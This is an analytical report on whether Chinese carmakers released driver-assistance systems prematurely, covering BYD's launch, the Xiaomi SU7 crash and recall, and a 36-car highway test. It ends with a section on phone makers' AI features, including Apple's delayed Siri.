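Some rivals announced their plans before BYD did. Changan said a day earlier that it would put lidar in cars priced around 100,000 yuan. Leapmotor, a start-up that had been following BYD's plans closely, announced lidar and assisted city driving for its B10, priced at about 150,000 yuan. Geely prepared a smart-driving strategy for March and cut the prices of some models. On the day of BYD's launch, Xpeng's chief executive promised a system comparable to Level 3 by the end of the year, according to a summary of Caixin Global's *How BYD Lowered the Bar for Buying a Smart Car in China* (2025). Xiaomi already sold cars with some driver assistance, and a fatal crash involving one of them in March drew attention to the safety of such systems.

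Analysts told Zhou that buyers might not yet choose a car for its driver assistance but might avoid a brand that lacked it. The firm that waits in the two-firm example faces the same pressure. One of the consultants, Wu Zhao of Roland Berger, thought that brand, design, price and dealers still mattered more to buyers. If so, a carmaker without driver assistance would have lost little at first, and carmakers were adding it partly because they expected buyers to want it later.

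Developing a driver-assistance system is expensive for a small carmaker. A consultant quoted by Zhou estimated that a company needed to make 300,000 to 500,000 cars to recover the investment. If development cost 1.5 billion yuan, for example, it would add 3,000 yuan to the cost of each car at a company that made 500,000 cars, and 15,000 yuan at one that made 100,000. A small carmaker can avoid this by buying from a supplier, which spreads the cost over several carmakers.

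Momenta became the largest of these suppliers. It had formed a joint venture with BYD in 2021 and helped develop the two lidar versions of God's Eye. Between March 2025 and February 2026, it had 65% of the independent market for city NOA, according to a consultancy report described in 金融界's *机构：Momenta在第三方城市NOA供应商市场份额达65%* (2026).

Horizon Robotics, which supplies the chips, shipped 2.2 million sets in the first half of 2026, and its share of chips for city NOA rose from 17.9% in 2025 to 22.8%, according to 证券之星's *风口词典丨智驾平权* (2026). Volkswagen used Horizon's chips in the ID.ERA 5S, a saloon with city NOA that went on sale for 114,900 yuan. QCraft, a software supplier, built city NOA that runs on a single Horizon chip for cars between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Nine models launch in succession as QCraft brings urban NOA* (2026). Li Auto used QCraft's software with a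 Horizon chip to switch on city NOA by over-the-air update in cars it had already sold.

Two days after BYD's launch, Huawei responded in part by offering interest-free and low-interest loans on an electric saloon it had developed with Chery. In November 2026 it introduced Xingchi, a separate brand for driver assistance, which it expects to appear in more than ten new models by 2027.

Suppliers that sell to all carmakers also shorten any one carmaker's lead. Domestic brands had used driver assistance to win buyers from foreign brands, but Volkswagen and Nissan could now buy much the same technology from the same suppliers. Being first therefore brought fewer extra sales, though carmakers without driver assistance still risked losing buyers.

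### One parts budget

Driver-assistance equipment comes out of the same parts budget as a car's battery, motor, cabin and chassis. If a carmaker cuts a car's price by 5,000 yuan and adds driver-assistance equipment that costs 7,000, it must save 12,000 yuan on other parts or earn 12,000 less per car. The 7,000 figure is realistic for early 2025. The drone maker DJI's car business sold a seven-camera package at that price, and a BYD employee told Zhou that BYD used it as a benchmark for its own cheap version. Even if the equipment cost only 3,000 yuan, the carmaker would have to save 8,000 yuan on other parts or earn that much less per car.

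Falling costs made it easier to include driver assistance as standard. The cost of the computer that processes sensor data for city NOA fell from about 8,000 yuan to about 2,000, according to 证券之星. Lidar cost more than 100,000 yuan in its early years, but by 2026 the average price of a driver-assistance lidar from RoboSense, one of the main makers, was below 2,000. Newer software also doesn't need a detailed map of each city, which saves the cost of making and updating one. By one industry estimate, larger volumes account for about 60% of the fall in cost and software for 40%.

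Suppliers also bore part of the price cuts. RoboSense shipped 170% more lidars in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its revenue grew much more slowly. Desay SV, which makes the computers, earned 5.5% less from driver assistance even as volumes rose. BYD had asked suppliers for a 10% discount from 2025, according to the Caixin Global summary. In late 2024 it was taking an average of 145 days to pay them.

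Mass production can make a lidar cheaper without making it worse, and lower prices put lidar in cars that would otherwise have relied on cameras alone. Savings are more dangerous when buyers cannot see what was cut. A specification sheet lists the number of lidars but seldom the months of testing, so a carmaker that needs to save 8,000 yuan per car will lose fewer sales by cutting testing than by removing a lidar.

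### How far driver assistance has spread

China's industry ministry has published penetration rates for Level 2 since 2020, though for different parts of the year.

| Period | Level 2 | NOA |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.2% | – |
| January–July 2021 | about 22.6% | – |
| First half of 2023 | 42.4% | about 7% (whole year) |
| January–July 2024 | about 56.1% | about 11% (first half) |
| January–July 2025 | 62.6% | – |
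| 2025 | 64.9% | – |
| 2026, as of July | 70.5% | 34.2% |

Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026) gives the figures for 2020 and all of 2025, Xinhua's *Over 40% new cars in China have combined driver assistance* (2023) gives the 2023 figure, and China Services Info's *draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone* gives the early 2025 figure. The rates for early 2024 and 2021 are calculated from ChinaEVHome's *China MIIT* (2025), which reports that the early 2025 rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than a year before and 40 points higher than in 2021. The latest figures come from a ministry official quoted in 唐's *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (2026). They are lower than the 80% that SAIC's president gave for mid-2026, but they belong to a longer series. The two early NOA figures are estimates from public data, not ministry figures.

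More than half of new cars had Level 2 before BYD's launch, so BYD did not make basic driver assistance common. Its launch also did not speed up the spread of Level 2 very much. The rate rose by about 14 points between the first half of 2023 and early 2024, by 6.5 points over the following year and by about 8 points over the year after that. NOA changed far more, going from about one new car in nine in early 2024 to one in three in 2026. This matters for safety because a car that changes lanes and takes junctions by itself has many more ways to go wrong than one that stays in its lane.

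Driver assistance also became more common in cheap cars. Among new energy vehicles (mostly battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars) priced under 100,000 yuan, the share with Level 2 rose from 17.4% to 37.8% during 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Among new energy vehicles at all prices, the share with Level 2 rose 13 points to 77.3%, the share with highway NOA doubled to 48.0%, and the share with city NOA rose from 7.1% to 18.7%. The increase in the cheapest cars is consistent with BYD's decision to equip the Seagull and similar models, but other carmakers were also adding the feature, and the figures do not separate BYD's cars from theirs.

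By the end of August 2026, about 61 million passenger cars in China had Level 2 driver assistance and about 15 million of those had NOA, according to 第一财经's *截至今年8月底，国内约6100万辆乘用车搭载组合驾驶辅助功能* (2026), but many of their owners seldom use the feature.

### Was BYD early or late?

BYD can also look like a latecomer that let others find the early faults and then sold a proven technology at a low price. Tesla introduced NOA in 2019, and Xpeng launched features similar to the Seagull's in early 2021, according to TechNode. Xpeng introduced city driver assistance in Guangzhou in late 2022, had extended it to most of China by February 2024, and brought driver assistance to a cheaper car, the MONA M03, later that year.

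That is a fair account of the technology, but BYD could still have released its own system too early, even though it arrived late. Xpeng's years on the road improved its own software. BYD developed its cheap version in-house, mainly around cameras, and could learn from its rivals' published results but not from their data. BYD also sells many more cars, nearly 4.3 million in 2024, so any fault would affect more people.

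BYD acted partly because it was late. Its chairman had mocked autonomous driving, but the company adopted driver assistance, the nearest thing to it, once rivals were selling it at prices close to BYD's own. A consultant who spoke anonymously told Zhou that BYD's mass-market sales were nearing saturation and that it needed smart technology to keep and expand its share. Citic's analysts were more optimistic and forecast that BYD's sales would grow by 22% in 2025. BYD therefore started this round of feature competition while its sales were still growing. The whole market slumped a year later, and saturation in 2026 made it harder for any carmaker to stop adding features.

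### Did curbs on price cutting push carmakers towards features?

If officials discourage discounts, carmakers might compete by adding equipment instead. Chinese officials have tried to restrain the price war since 2025. The industry ministry criticised it that spring, and in June BYD and other large carmakers promised to pay their suppliers within 60 days.

Guidelines issued by three government bodies in September 2026 told carmakers to avoid disruptive price wars abroad, but did not cover the domestic market (Yu, 2026, *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*). In a commentary, *Zombie Automakers Are Fueling China’s Export Chaos*, Zhai (2026) argues that the trouble abroad stems from the price war at home, which local protectionism keeps going.

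On October 15, 2026, officials from four departments met more than 30 carmakers to address the home market. The officials told the companies to resist "irrational competition", test new designs thoroughly and avoid exaggerated or misleading advertising, according to Xinhua's *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety* (2026). They also promised inspections and said they would publish the cases of companies that broke the rules.

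Reports disagree on whether the pressure has worked. Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, says the price war is cooling as regulators push carmakers to compete on technology and service. Eight days earlier, Gasgoo had found no sign that the price war was stopping, and called the October meeting largely guidance and a warning. Gasgoo's account is more convincing because it gives examples. At the end of September, Tesla cut the price of every Model 3 by 5,000 yuan and of some Model Ys by 7,000 yuan. Among petrol and diesel models whose prices fell in April, the average cut was 23,000 yuan, or about 17%.

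The timing also suggests that the curbs did not start the trend, because Tesla's revamped Model Y, Xpeng's MONA M03 and BYD's God's Eye all came before the official criticism in 2025. The curbs could still have strengthened it. To a buyer who wants driver assistance, a free system worth 3,000 yuan is as good as a 3,000-yuan discount, but a regulator can easily spot the discount and may welcome the system as innovation. A carmaker ordered to stop cutting prices would therefore have good reason to offer the system instead.

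The penetration rates don't show whether pressure from officials led carmakers to add driver assistance. Level 2 spread only slightly faster in the year after mid-2025 than in the year before, and cheaper parts or buyers' tastes could explain the difference. Companies had long competed on price in small electric cars, but many buyers of these cars are now willing to pay more for space and equipment, according to Gasgoo's *A0-segment pure EV market, upheaval?* (2026). Carmakers would therefore have had a reason to add features to those cars even without pressure from officials.

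### The Guangzhou show of November 2026

By the Guangzhou motor show in November 2026, lidar was available in cars costing less than 150,000 yuan. Gasgoo's *The Next Battle for High-End Intelligent Driving Lies Below RMB 150,000* (2026) lists three announcements from a single day. Dongfeng Nissan offered the NX7 Ultra, with lidar and Momenta's software, at a limited-time price of 139,900 yuan. Changan's Deepal brand announced a lidar version of its L07 with Huawei's new Xingchi system, starting at 149,900 yuan. Leapmotor's new Lafa5 started at 102,800 yuan, and a version with lidar cost less than 130,000 yuan. Two or three years earlier, such equipment would have been the main selling point of a car costing 200,000 to 300,000 yuan.

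An executive at Gasgoo's research arm said in September that lidar and advanced driver assistance were already available in cars priced at about 80,000 yuan. He thought advanced systems could eventually reach nearly 90% of new cars. Carmakers would then gain little by offering one but would find it very hard to leave one out.

Nio, Xpeng, Li Auto and Leapmotor, the start-ups that had led in driver assistance, launched no new models at the show, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese EV Makers Tap the Brakes on New Model Launches*, which presumably counts the Lafa5 as an update. Xpeng's third-quarter loss had more than doubled from a year earlier to 868 million yuan, and Leapmotor's profit had fallen 73% to 40 million yuan. Xpeng's chief executive had said in April that hardware would change less often and that more new functions would arrive by over-the-air update. This approach saves money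 on new models and makes early release easier, because a company can sell the car now and send the rest of the software later.

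## How immature were the driver-assistance systems on sale?

Less than seven weeks after BYD's launch, three university students died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been steering itself along a highway until seconds before it crashed. The SU7 was the first car from Xiaomi, which is better known for phones. Most of the public evidence on how well these systems worked comes from the crash, the recall that followed and a large road test that summer.

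### The Xiaomi crash of 29 March 2025

The students were driving from Hubei province to Anhui for an exam. Near the city of Tongling, roadworks had closed their side of the highway, and barriers diverted traffic into a lane on the opposite side. Three days after the crash, Xiaomi published a log of the car's last minutes, available in English in Zhitongcaijing's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident”*.

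| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA comes on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Alarm for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steers 1 degree right, with the brake pedal at 38% |
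| 22:44:26–28 | The car hits a concrete barrier; last confirmed speed about 97 km/h |
| 22:44:28 | The car's automatic emergency call starts |

The driver had two to four seconds between the warning and the impact. She took over in about one second, faster than the 2.3-second average response to an urgent alert that TechNode (2025) cites from the US road safety agency.

Whether she could have stopped depends on where in that range the true figure lies. According to the newspaper article *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025), the warning came about 64 metres from the obstacle. A car covers 64 metres in two seconds at 116 km/h, so the newspaper may have calculated this distance from the log. Under hard braking on a dry road, a car slows by about 8 metres per second every second and needs about 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. A driver who takes one second to react has only 32 metres left and would still hit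 the barrier at about 83 km/h. With four seconds, she would have had nearly twice the distance, enough to stop under hard braking, but she braked more gently than that. Engineers quoted in KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* said that hard braking usually takes about 60% of the pedal, and that turning the wheel so far at that speed could easily cause a skid.

The warning could have come late even if nothing malfunctioned. An industry insider told KrASIA that camera-based systems like the SU7's detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a highway, but much less reliably beyond 60. TechNode mentions a Chinese guideline from September 2024 that suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver taking back control. A car that detects an obstacle 100 metres away can give ten seconds' notice only if it is travelling at 36 km/h or less. Xiaomi could argue that a driver using a Level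 2 system should be watching the road and shouldn't need a warning.

The car also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that works at up to 135 km/h. Xiaomi said the system detects vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers but does not respond to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals (Zhang, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*). Carmakers set such limits partly to avoid needless sudden stops. The system therefore seems to have ignored the barrier by design.

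Xiaomi's log is the main source for the speed, the warning and the takeover. The company gave the data to the police, but no independent body has publicly confirmed it. The log can't show whether the driver was looking at the road in the seven and a half minutes after the warning to hold the wheel, or whether signs had warned her about the roadworks. Relatives said the doors would not unlock after the crash. Xiaomi replied that it had not had access to the wreck and couldn't tell. In July 2026 虎嗅's *小米SU7* (2026) stated as fact that the doors had locked, but cited no finding.

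*Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* (Shen) reported at the time that Tongling's authorities had set up a special investigation team. No official finding on the cause seems to have become public by December 2026. In a live broadcast in February 2026, Xiaomi described some of the obstacles, saying that the carmaker may not examine the car during an investigation and generally may not disclose details without the regulator's approval (Internet Info Agency, 2026). By contrast, the press had a forensic report on the October 2025 crash of a Xiaomi SU7 Ultra in Chengdu within five months. According to *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (City News Service, 2026), the report's main conclusions were that the car was speeding severely and that the driver died in the fire, not from the impact. No comparable findings are available for the Tongling crash, where the behaviour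 of the driver-assistance system matters much more.

### The recall

On September 19, 2025, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard SU7s, about a third of the SU7s it had sold. According to the notice, translated in TAIBO's *Partial vehicles with L2 assisted driving pose safety hazards* (2025), the cars did not adequately recognize, warn of or handle "extreme special scenarios" while highway NOA was on. This could raise the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly.

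The notice does not mention Tongling, but two days before it appeared, the industry ministry had published a draft safety standard with a highway roadworks test much like the crash scene (Wu, 2025, *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*). If the regulator had roadworks in mind, "extreme" is too strong a word. The engineers who spoke to KrASIA called the situation common on real roads but hard for the technology.

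Xiaomi corrected the defect with an over-the-air update. According to The Bamboo Works, the update improved how the car controls its speed and added a "dynamic speed" function. If the update makes the car slow down where its cameras have a short view, it could help a lot even with the same cameras. From 80 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard stops in about 53 metres, less than the 64 metres the students may have had. Xiaomi has not published test results showing how much the update helps at a barrier like the one in Tongling.

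Xiaomi released the correction on the same day as a general update that added a pet mode and apps such as Weibo and Apple Music, according to China EV Home's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 110,000 SU7 Standard Edition EVs, Pushes Autumn OTA Upgrade* (2025). An owner could easily have mistaken the correction for another improvement. The recall was Xiaomi's second of this kind that year, after one in January for the parking assistance in about 30,000 cars. The September recall included cars built as late as August 30, so Xiaomi kept making cars with the defect for five months after the crash.

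In March 2026 Xiaomi launched a new SU7 with lidar and better radar in every version, mechanical outside door handles and backup power for the locks. Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026) reports that materials cost about 20,000 yuan more per car, while the price rose by 4,000 yuan. The added materials included a faster computer and other equipment, so the safety features alone cost less than 20,000 yuan. Owners of the old model got no lidar. In August 2026 Xiaomi recalled 390,435 SU7s over their door handles. AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million EVs in mainland China* reports that the wider recall covered 4.27 million electric cars from nine makers.

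The crash probably reduced Xiaomi's sales, but not for long. Orders for the SU7 fell from 83,400 in March 2025 to 35,600 in April, according to Citi figures in Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). March had been unusually strong, but April's orders were still a third below February's. Buyers were also angry about an expensive carbon-fibre bonnet that did not work as advertised. Xiaomi still delivered 411,000 cars over the year. For a company with a popular product, the future business lost after a fatal crash (R in the worked example) may be smaller than expected, and so may do less to discourage early release.

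### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

Like Xiaomi's, other carmakers' systems had trouble with obstacles. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car website owned by TikTok's parent ByteDance, published a test of 36 cars that it had run with the state broadcaster CCTV. The organisers closed a highway and staged imminent accidents with mannequins, dummy vehicles and other cars driving nearby. The highway scenes included a car cutting in abruptly, a stationary truck at unlit roadworks and a dummy wild boar, according to EVMagz.

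| | Cars | Scenarios | Runs | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 36 | 6 | 183 | 44 | 24% |
| City | 26 | 9 | 233 | 103 | 44% |

*Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (China EV Home, 2025) reports that no car passed every test and that the cars failed 139 highway runs. The "216 crashes" in Electrek's (2025) headline is the number of cars multiplied by the number of highway scenarios, not a count of crashes.

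In the night roadworks test, four months after the Tongling crash, 47% of cars avoided the danger, according to Bridging News. The obstacle included a truck, which is easier for such systems to handle than a concrete barrier because emergency braking normally responds to vehicles. In the city test, 58% of cars stopped safely for a running child.

Two Teslas, the Model 3 and Model X, did best, passing five of the six highway scenarios, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). BYD's Denza and the Aito M9, which uses Huawei's system, each failed three. The Denza and the Aito have lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras, so a lack of lidar can't fully explain poor results, and better software seems to have mattered more.

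The test caused a heated debate, and a carmaker could reasonably object that each car faced each scenario only once. A car that would pass half of its highway runs over many repeats has only a 31% chance of passing exactly three out of six, and it could easily pass two or four. Much of the ranking in the middle is therefore luck. Tesla's result is harder to explain by luck, because if every car had the same 24% chance of passing each scenario, only about one car in 260 would pass five or more.

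The organisers also chose dangerous scenes. Most journeys contain no such emergency, so a failure rate of 76% in staged emergencies does not mean that the cars crash often in normal traffic. Level 2 systems also rely on the driver, so the result is best read as a measure of how often a driver would have had to step in. It is still a bad result, because in several of these scenes the driver would have had only a second or two to react.

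No later test in China seems to have compared as many cars running NOA, and tests abroad measure other things. In June 2025 the European safety body Euro NCAP graded assisted driving on how well each car keeps the driver engaged and what backup it provides if something goes wrong. Its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gave four cars the top grade and named Tesla among those that could do better. In 2026 a Tesla Model Y became the first car to meet a new American benchmark for driver assistance, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla Model Y becomes first vehicle to pass NHTSA’s eight-point ADAS test*, but that benchmark covers safety features such as emergency braking, not navigation. Tesla's results may differ because a system can drive well and still do a poor job of keeping its driver alert.

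### Installed but seldom used

Many owners leave the most advanced features switched off. Zhang Xiaoyu, an executive at Changan, said in 2026 that 20.9% of new cars had city NOA but that its usage rate was below 6.3%, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026). The usage rate could mean several things. If it is the share of equipped owners who use the feature, less than about 1.3% of new cars have city NOA in regular use. If it is a share of all new cars, less than about 30% of equipped owners use it. It could also be a share of kilometres or driving time.

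A survey of owners by the broker Soochow Securities fits the second meaning. In it, 31% said they often used city NOA and 20% said they were afraid to. Gasgoo also reports that over 70% rarely or never used it, but this and the 31% figure can both be right only if they describe different groups. The survey shows that regular users are a minority, but not how small a minority.

Low usage limits the harm a bad system can do, as in the worked example, but it doesn't make the system safer. If owners used city NOA for 6.3% of their driving and an advertising campaign raised that to 25%, crashes involving it would roughly quadruple.

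In July 2025 BYD promised to cover damage caused by its automatic parking, and usage of the feature then rose from 21% to 93%, according to Gasgoo. Parking is slow and rarely kills anyone, so this rise did little harm and may have saved owners some trouble. In May 2026 BYD made a similar promise for city driving, where a sudden rise in usage would have much more serious consequences.

Some owners avoid city NOA for reasons other than distrust: they have short commutes, like driving or never learned how to switch it on. But a fifth of owners are afraid of it, which is a lot for a feature that carmakers use to sell cars. Their fear may be reasonable, since some engineers who build these systems told KrASIA that they avoid using them at night.

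The people who trust the system most are most at risk. The SU7's driver had often told her mother that it was safe and the technology proven, according to a local news report cited by KrASIA. Average usage is therefore a poor measure of the danger to enthusiasts. The Changan and Soochow figures are also for city driving, and drivers may use highway NOA, the feature that was on before the Tongling crash, much more.

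### Were the systems premature?

The evidence against the SU7's highway NOA is fairly strong, but it lacks the most telling kind, a public document showing that Xiaomi released the system before finishing its own tests or that managers overruled anyone. Engineers knew of weaknesses across the industry. One told KrASIA that a leading carmaker had seen more than 100 smart-parking demonstrations fail in its showrooms and was dealing with over 20,000 complaints about driver assistance. But the account is anonymous, was published soon after a notorious crash, and doesn't show what any company knew when it released its product.

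The SU7 performed roughly as Xiaomi's user manual described, but not as well as the industry's advertising suggested. The manual said the collision warning might miss animals, fallen rocks and construction materials. Few drivers remember such a list, however, and companies were selling these systems with much vaguer and grander language. A driver who believed the advertising would have expected the car to cope with roadworks. In April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash, the industry ministry told companies to stop overstating what the technology could do, according to Caixin's *State Reins In 'Autonomous' Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025).

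Xiaomi was also late in adding a basic safeguard, a new speed function that arrived about 18 months after the SU7 went on sale. A careful human driver slows down when they can't see far enough ahead to stop, and Xiaomi could have foreseen that its cars would encounter roadworks at night. The missing lidar is weaker evidence of immaturity, because the Teslas did well without it.

In the recall, the regulator also named a defect in the highway system itself. Together with the late safeguard, this is good evidence that Xiaomi released highway NOA too early, at least for use at night at 116 km/h. The evidence about other carmakers comes mainly from Dongchedi's test. One failed run is not enough to show that a particular model was released too early, but with a pass rate of 24% across 36 cars, it would be surprising if Xiaomi's were the only premature system on sale.

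### Safety claims without crash rates

Carmakers say that their systems are safe, but they rarely publish the figures needed to check this. BYD described the accident rate of its automatic parking as near zero after usage rose to 93%. It did not say how many parking manoeuvres this covered, what counted as an accident or how often drivers have accidents when they park manually. Xiaomi said that its emergency braking worked much like comparable systems in the industry. That may be true, but it does not show that the braking is adequate if none of these systems respond to barriers.

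A useful measure of safety would be the crash rate per kilometre with the system on, compared with the rate for similar drivers on similar roads without it. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Suppose drivers have one crash per million km on highways and four in cities, and drive equally far on both, so that their overall average is 2.5. A system used only on highways, with 1.5 crashes per million km, would have a crash rate 40% below the drivers' overall average but 50% above their highway average.

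A count of driver-assistance crashes must also include those that happen just after the driver takes over. At Tongling, NOA had been off for one to three seconds when the car hit the barrier. A company that counted only crashes with the system on would leave out this one, the best-known driver-assistance crash in China.

Large carmakers probably have enough data to do this properly. If a million cars each drove 10,000 km a year in cities and used city NOA for 6.3% of that distance, they would cover 630 million km a year using the system. At one fatal crash per 100 million km, they would have about six fatal crashes a year, and many more without deaths. After the Tongling crash, an expert quoted in 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) proposed requiring carmakers to upload records of emergency braking and takeover times to a third party, so that investigators would not depend on the maker for them. The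 article also suggests giving buyers the results of tests in extreme situations.

### What reviewers may publish

Buyers can't see crash rates, so they depend on independent tests, which China has made riskier and more expensive to publish. On July 17, 2026, Xiaomi announced that a court had sentenced a video blogger to one year and eight months in prison for damaging the reputation of its products. His August 2024 video claimed to test a Xiaomi car by crashing it into another brand's car. According to Xiaomi's account of the judgment, reported in 每日经济新闻's *爆款“小米汽车碰撞测评”视频博主一审判了* (2026), he had deliberately fabricated and spread false information. The case concerned crash protection rather than driver assistance, and the test was misrepresented, not an honest one with an unwelcome result.

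Carmakers have also won civil cases. One court ordered a blogger with 1.4 million followers to pay BYD 2.01 million yuan after he invented a fuel consumption figure for one of its cars. Another ordered the trade outlet AutoReport to apologise to Xiaomi and pay it 5 million yuan. Sums this large could close a small publisher, even one that made an honest mistake.

The authorities have targeted selective reporting as well as fabrication. In December 2025 China's internet regulator announced action against several accounts, including one called "智驾安全榜" (roughly, "smart-driving safety rankings"), for publishing only some of their test data and drawing misleading conclusions. In June 2026 it issued rules for online product tests. Anyone who publishes a test of a product's functions or performance must now have a licensed laboratory carry it out to the relevant standards, and must keep the samples,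 data and video so that others can trace the results. Reviewers may not compare similar products using different methods or quote a laboratory's report out of context.

Some of this should help buyers. Traceable data would have made it easier to settle arguments over Dongchedi's test, and any good tester would accept the ban on inconsistent comparisons. But a blogger who can't afford a laboratory may have to stop testing, and a laboratory that follows existing standards may miss dangers they don't yet cover. Dongchedi's staged highway emergencies were useful partly because no standard existed for them. It is also unclear whether an owner who films their own car failing at a junction counts as conducting a test.

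The penalties fall mainly on unfavourable reviews, because a carmaker has no reason to sue over praise. If reviewers publish every good result but withhold half of the bad ones out of fear, a system that fails 40 runs out of 100 will appear to fail only 20 of the 80 published runs, or 25%. Buyers would then take longer to discover a bad system, so a careless carmaker would have less to lose. Licensed laboratories may be more careful than bloggers, but those that also earn fees from carmakers have a reason to be lenient, like the New York garages that passed more cars when their customers could easily go elsewhere.

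## Did phone makers release AI features too early, or only advertise them?

Phone makers did both. Apple advertised a more capable version of its assistant Siri about two years before releasing it. In the meantime, Apple released a news summariser that put false headlines under the BBC's logo. In China, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE sold a phone whose assistant could operate other companies' apps, and several of those companies blocked the assistant within days.

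### Why phone makers turned to AI

Owners keep their phones for years and new models improve little, so makers need a new reason for people to upgrade. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) quotes the analyst Liu Dingding, who argues that competing on specifications helps makers less as phones mature. He thinks AI now does more to set phones apart because it changes what they can do.

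Google put a small version of its Gemini model on the Pixel 8 Pro in December 2023, and Samsung launched its Galaxy AI features with the S24 phones the following month. Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024. Buyers who later sued Apple alleged that it had wanted to stand out from competitors that seemed to be winning the AI race, according to Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*. The allegation is weak evidence of Apple's motive, but it is consistent with the order of events.

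The research firm Counterpoint forecast in June 2026 that 45% of phones shipped worldwide that year would support generative AI, rising to 52% in 2027, according to *第二代豆包手机开售，智能体手机到了交卷时间* (深眸财经, 2026). These figures don't measure how many people use the AI features.

### Did buyers want it?

Many people use the AI on their phones, but they wouldn't necessarily buy a phone to get it. The assistants of the six largest Chinese phone makers had 535 million users by September 2025, compared with 287 million for standalone AI apps, according to Caixin Global (2025). Built-in assistants have a big advantage in this comparison because they come with the phone and can be opened with a single button press.

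The number of people using built-in AI grew by 14.0% in a year, while the number using AI apps grew by 85.4%, according to 虎嗅网's *二代豆包手机首销破亿，AI智能体手机规模化面临平销与渠道挑战* (2026). The article concludes that most people can get the AI they want without replacing their phone, and that AI is not yet a decisive reason to upgrade. Chinese phone sales had by then fallen for five straight quarters, although higher memory prices would have hurt sales even if the new features had been popular.

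Apple's sales are also hard to reconcile with strong demand for AI. Its shipments held steady through the slump in the third quarter of 2026, although the new Siri came out only in the last weeks of that quarter. Apple's customers may have stayed because switching is inconvenient, and they might have bought more iPhones if Siri had arrived on time. Still, two years without the advertised assistant did not obviously damage Apple's position. The sales gain from early release (G in the worked example) may therefore be small for a phone maker with loyal customers, even if managers believe it is large.

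### Siri, from advertisement to release

In June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple showed a version of Siri that could understand what was on a user's phone and take actions inside apps. That autumn it sold the iPhone 16 as a phone built to run Apple Intelligence, with advertisements that featured the new Siri. Apple released text editing, image generation and a link to ChatGPT in stages over the following months, but not the new Siri. It admitted the delay in March 2025, more than five months after the iPhone 16 went on sale, according to Engadget's *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri*. Apple withdrew the advertisements and later agreed to settle a class action by buyers.

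Mike Rockwell, who took charge of Siri in 2025, gave Apple's explanation in June 2026, in remarks published in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*. His team had built a first version on top of the old Siri and added tool calling, which lets a language model trigger functions in other software. "We had it working," he said, but "we didn't feel it was really delivering on the vision". Apple also had a more ambitious design, so it dropped the first version and rebuilt Siri from scratch.

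Apple has an interest in describing a failure as a matter of high standards. "Working" could mean that the first version succeeded nearly every time or only in a demonstration, and Rockwell gave no error rate. He also said that the team had built that version "last year", meaning 2025. If he meant that literally, Apple was advertising the new Siri in autumn 2024 before it had even the version it later rejected. But the main point of his account is believable, because Apple did hold the product back for another year and got bad publicity for the delay.

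The rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, relies on technology from Google, a competitor. The companies reached an agreement in January 2026, and Apple presented the new Siri in June. According to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026), some requests run on the phone, some run on Apple's servers, and others go to a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Fortune (2026) reports that the new Siri fulfils what Apple first promised in 2024. Apple released it on September 14, 2026, 27 months after the first demonstration, though problems remained for users in the EU and China, according to Holt's *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (2026).

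Siri is partly a counterexample to the claim that competition in a saturated market makes firms release AI too early. Apple waited even though it was behind its competitors in a market with few new buyers and had already promised the feature. IDC's *WWDC 2026* (2026) notes that Apple has rarely tried to be first to a trend, so a firm with a different history might have released the first version.

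The early advertising may even have made it easier to delay the release. In the worked example, a firm wins buyers from its rival only by releasing the feature. But shoppers can't test software that is due in a later update, so a firm can win the same sale with a promise. If the promise alone earns the firm the whole gain of 60, releasing the unfinished feature earns it nothing more, and it would have to pay 20 for the harm. The firm then does best to advertise now and release later, as long as buyers believe the promise and any penalty for the delay is small. This strategy would work less well a second time, because buyers would remember the first delay. Nobody knows how many people bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri, so this is only a possible explanation.

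### False headlines under the BBC's logo

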